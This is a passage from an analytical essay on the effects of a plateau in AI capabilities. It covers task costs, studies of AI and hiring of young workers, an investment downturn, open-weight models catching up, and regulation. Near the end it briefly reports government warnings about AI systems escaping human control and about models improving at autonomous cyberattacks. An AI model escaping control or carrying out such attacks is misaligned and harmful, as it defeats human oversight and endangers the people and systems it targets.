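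A plateau could encourage companies to reorganise. A company that builds a process around a model's weaknesses may waste the effort if the next model doesn't have them, so waiting makes sense while models change every few months. If models were stable, the same investment would stay useful for longer. This is an inference, since the survey did not measure how many companies are waiting for this reason.

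### The price of a finished task

Existing capabilities would also get cheaper, but the price per task does not always follow the price per token. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, the cost of reaching the same score fell about threefold even though each token became more expensive. Many companies have instead seen their costs rise while tokens became cheaper. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, companies' use of tokens has grown faster than prices have fallen, partly because they give AI more complex work. One in five respondents said operating costs limited their organisation's use of AI.

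Human checking adds to the cost of using an agent. On the Kotlin benchmark, the best agent solved 75.3% of tasks at 84 cents per attempt. The table shows the cost of one correct result if the agent retries after each failure. It assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that an employee who checks the work costs $60 an hour.

| | A computer checks each attempt at no cost | An employee spends 10 minutes on each attempt |
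|---|---|---|
| Current price and success rate | $1.12 | $14.40 |
| AI price falls tenfold | $0.11 | $13.39 |
| Success rate rises to 95% | $0.88 | $11.41 |

If models stalled, prices could keep falling while success rates hardly changed. Users would then gain most where a computer can check the result. Elsewhere, even free tokens would save them little unless they found quicker ways to check the results. Prices might also fall more slowly than they do now. If the only improvement were the 30% a year from better chips, the price of a fixed amount of computation would take more than two and a half years to halve.

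### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most prominent evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work language models could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose about 10% in the other three.

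Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the other occupations rather than from lost jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

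Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), another Census Bureau paper, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state.

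That decline in hiring began immediately after ChatGPT's release, which seems too early for AI to be the whole cause. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* points out that only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023. The survey question was narrower until November 2025, covering only AI use in producing goods or services, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). Even so, few firms could have reorganised their hiring around AI by then.

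### Remote work as an alternative explanation

Working from home could explain much of the same pattern, because it makes beginners harder to supervise and train. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) show that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. The rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order.

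Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested AI and remote work separately, high exposure to either was associated with a junior share of new hires about five percentage points lower by 2025 than in occupations with little exposure. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

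The timing also favours remote work as the explanation, since the junior share of hiring started to fall in early 2022, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. In a separate study, the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers*, 2026).

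Both explanations could be partly right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work, and their data include the first half of 2026, when more firms used AI. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work made junior jobs easier to automate by separating out their routine tasks and putting them in machine-readable form.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment from June to August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when the measure included people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed, which raised the rate by nearly two percentage points.

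Their finding doesn't contradict the payroll data. A graduate who cannot get a programming job and works in a shop instead lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. The national survey they used also has too few young people in each occupation to detect small changes reliably.

### What happened when companies adopted a coding assistant

Raymond and Dillon (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of AI in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They studied 5,414 companies that already stored their code on GitHub. Large companies review contracts for services like this on a fixed schedule, and these schedules were in place before GitHub began selling its Copilot assistant to companies in January 2023. Companies with early reviews were therefore more likely to adopt Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

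One year after a review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for a review. For companies that adopted Copilot because of the review, Raymond and Dillon estimate that it reduced technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. The companies did not lose or dismiss more staff than before.

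The estimate assumes that reviews affect hiring only through Copilot. The evidence supports this, since reviews had no effect on hiring before Copilot existed or on the hiring of accountants and similar staff afterwards. But the result applies to large companies, and people they did not hire may have found work elsewhere. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions. If such a limited tool reduced junior hiring, a plateau in 2027 would not protect junior jobs, because many companies would still be adopting much better tools.

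Raymond and Dillon found that early adopters of AI were already hiring more people before Copilot existed, so a simple comparison of hiring cannot separate the effect of AI from the growth of successful firms. This limitation applies to a study of more than 21,000 American firms, cited in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), in which the heaviest spenders on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% in the two years after adoption.

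### Why junior posts go before whole occupations

An agent can reduce the need for junior staff even if it can't do anyone's whole job. In a hypothetical team of six senior and four junior engineers, the juniors spend 70% of their time on well-specified tasks and the seniors spend 20%. An agent does 80% of these well-specified tasks, but only seniors can check its work, and checking takes a quarter of the time saved. The table gives the amount of work in full-time posts.

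| Type of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Well-specified tasks still done by people | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Other work that juniors can do | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Other work that needs a senior | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Checking the agent | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 10.0 | 7.6 |

The team still needs all six seniors, who now have a little time left for simpler work, but fewer than two of its four juniors. If one junior leaves or is ready for promotion every six months, the company can shrink the team within about a year by not replacing them. This would resemble the pattern in the studies, where companies hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more workers.

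Higher demand for software could save some of these jobs, but output would have to rise by about a third to keep ten people busy, and more than seven of them would then have to be senior staff. New jobs may also appear later and at different firms. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, and finds in American data that each generation of new firms retains about 80% of its initial employment. If AI follows this pattern, data from existing employers will overstate lasting job losses.

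Managers tend to expect faster job cuts than they make. In 2025, 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The share expecting cuts over the following year has since risen to 39%.

A plateau could make the loss of junior posts more harmful in the long run. If agents stay narrow, companies will still need experienced engineers in the 2030s, whereas they would have little reason to train more if agents were about to replace senior engineers too. Engineers gain that experience by starting in junior posts, but each company has a reason to leave the training to others, because a trained employee can go to a competitor. A shortage of experienced staff is therefore plausible, although it would take years to appear in the data.

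### What an investment downturn would do

Investors would probably feel a slowdown much sooner than workers, because share prices depend on expected growth. Suppose a company makes $10 billion a year in profit, and investors expect it to make $100 billion in five years and to be worth 20 times that, or $2 trillion. If profit reaches only $40 billion, and weaker prospects reduce the multiple to 12, the company is worth $480 billion. That is 76% less than investors expected, even though its profit has quadrupled.

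Chip makers face a similar problem. A cloud company that has 100,000 chips and wants 200,000 must buy 100,000 more. If it wants only 20% more the following year, it buys 40,000, not counting replacements. Its orders fall by 60% even though it is running more chips than ever. The chip maker may already have built a factory to fill the larger orders.

Who bears the losses depends on the contracts. Shareholders usually lose first, but suppliers that have guaranteed their customers' payments can also lose heavily, as Broadcom could on the $30 billion of debt it supports for Anthropic's chips. Suppose the borrower repays this debt in equal yearly instalments over five years at 5.75% interest, paying about $7.1 billion a year. If Anthropic stopped paying after two years, about $19 billion would still be outstanding. If the chips could then earn only half as much from other customers, the shortfall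 would be about $9.5 billion, and Broadcom would bear most of it.

Households could also lose money through pension funds that own AI shares, or pay higher electricity bills if a utility built power lines for a data centre that never opened.

A plateau in capabilities would not necessarily cause these losses. If use kept spreading, data centres could switch chips from training new models to running existing ones, and laboratories could spend less on research. A downturn becomes likely when revenue falls short of what companies need to repay their debts. That could happen even while models improve, if customers do not find the improvements worth paying for.

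### How far the telecoms bust is a fair comparison

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, partly because of a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. Some equipment makers had lent money to their customers, so they lost both orders and loans when those customers failed. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002.

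AI investment has some of the same weaknesses as the telecoms boom, including large debts, support from suppliers and plans based on exponential growth. Technical progress could also add to a surplus of capacity. During the telecoms boom, better equipment let each fibre carry far more traffic, and better algorithms now let each chip serve more users.

Demand is the main difference so far. Much of the new fibre lay unused for years, whereas AI customers ran into usage limits in 2026 and chip rental prices rose. Several of the biggest data centre investors also have large profits from other businesses, which many of the failed telecoms companies lacked. These differences make a wave of bankruptcies among the largest cloud companies unlikely, but they offer less protection to smaller firms that borrow to buy the chips they rent out.

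An AI bust would also leave less behind than the telecoms bust, whose fibre stayed useful for decades and gave later internet companies cheap capacity. AI chips may be worth running for only about five years, so universities and start-ups would have much less time to use them cheaply. Buildings and grid connections would last longer.

### Open-weight models would catch up

A plateau would also weaken the companies at the frontier by giving their competitors time to catch up. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The estimate predates Claude Mythos, so the current lag may be longer. At the recent pace of 14 index points a year, a three-month lag corresponds to 3.5 points.

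If the frontier slowed to seven points a year while open-weight models kept gaining 14, open-weight models would close a 3.5-point gap in six months and a 14-point gap in two years. They could plausibly keep up this pace for a while, because reproducing a known result is easier than finding a new one. Their developers can learn from published methods and train on the answers of stronger models.

Copying an existing model also gets cheaper over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and each dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $66 million in two years. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly if compute growth slowed, but a competitor would still need far less money than the original developer.

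Several things could prevent this. A chip shortage would also affect open-weight developers, many of whom already have fewer chips. Companies that now give their models away might stop if investors demanded profits. The leaders could also keep customers through better reliability, security and support, even if rival models had similar benchmark scores.

The Government Office for Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the frontier until 2030, while capabilities behind the frontier increasingly become commodities. In a plateau, this commoditisation would probably matter more than the dominance of a few companies, because frontier models would offer customers less of an advantage. Prices would move closer to the cost of running the models. Users would benefit, but laboratories would find it harder to recover their training costs, and therefore to fund the research that might end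 the plateau.

### Existing cyber capabilities would keep spreading

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found that the models are rapidly getting better at carrying out cyberattacks without human help. Its 2026 results exceeded the earlier trend. The tests take place in controlled environments, which can be easier to attack than a well-defended company, but they measure abilities that some models already have.

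Such abilities would reach more people even if models stopped improving. Once open-weight models match today's frontier models, attackers can use these abilities without safeguards, and developers cannot withdraw a model once people have copied it. Falling prices would also let attackers make more attempts, and criminals could build simple tools around a model that people with little skill could use. The Government Office for Science warns that AI could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability, through cyberattacks, the misuse of scientific knowledge or systems that escape human control.

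A plateau would still help defenders because they could work through a fixed list of problems. Suppose current models can find 100 flaws in a company's software, and its engineers repair ten a month. If models stop improving, the company finishes in ten months. If a better model arrives every four months and exposes another 60 flaws, the engineers repair only 40 in that time, and the list grows by 20.

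This advantage depends on defenders finding the flaws first and on customers installing the repairs. Hospitals and factories often run old equipment that is hard to update. For them, a plateau could mean that attackers get better tools while the defences stay the same. Governments could reduce the danger by paying to replace the most important systems before open-weight models catch up.

### What regulators and researchers could do with more time

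Slower progress would help regulators because laws take a long time to write and apply. If a law takes two years, the frontier would move 28 index points in that time at the recent pace, nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and 14 points at half that pace. At the slower pace, rules and safety tests designed for one generation of models would be more likely to fit the models in use when they take effect.

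Evidence would also stay relevant for longer. Raymond and Dillon published their study of Copilot in November 2026, more than 16 months after their data ended, and by then companies were using much more capable agents. If models had changed little in that time, the study would have described current technology. Safety researchers could run experiments that are hardly worthwhile today, such as leaving an agent in charge of a codebase for a year and checking how its behaviour changes.

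Slower progress would give people more time to prepare for advanced AI, but this helps only if they use it. A financial downturn could reduce budgets for safety research, and politicians might lose interest if AI no longer seemed urgent. Voluntary commitments could also weaken, since laboratories short of money would have stronger reasons to release products quickly.

The plateau could also end suddenly. If a laboratory's computing power doubled every year during a three-year plateau, the laboratory would have eight times as much by the end. A new method that used this computing power well could then produce a larger jump than the same method would today, and competitors with similar stocks of chips could copy it quickly. Regulators would therefore need to keep tracking computing power and testing unreleased models even while benchmark scores were flat.
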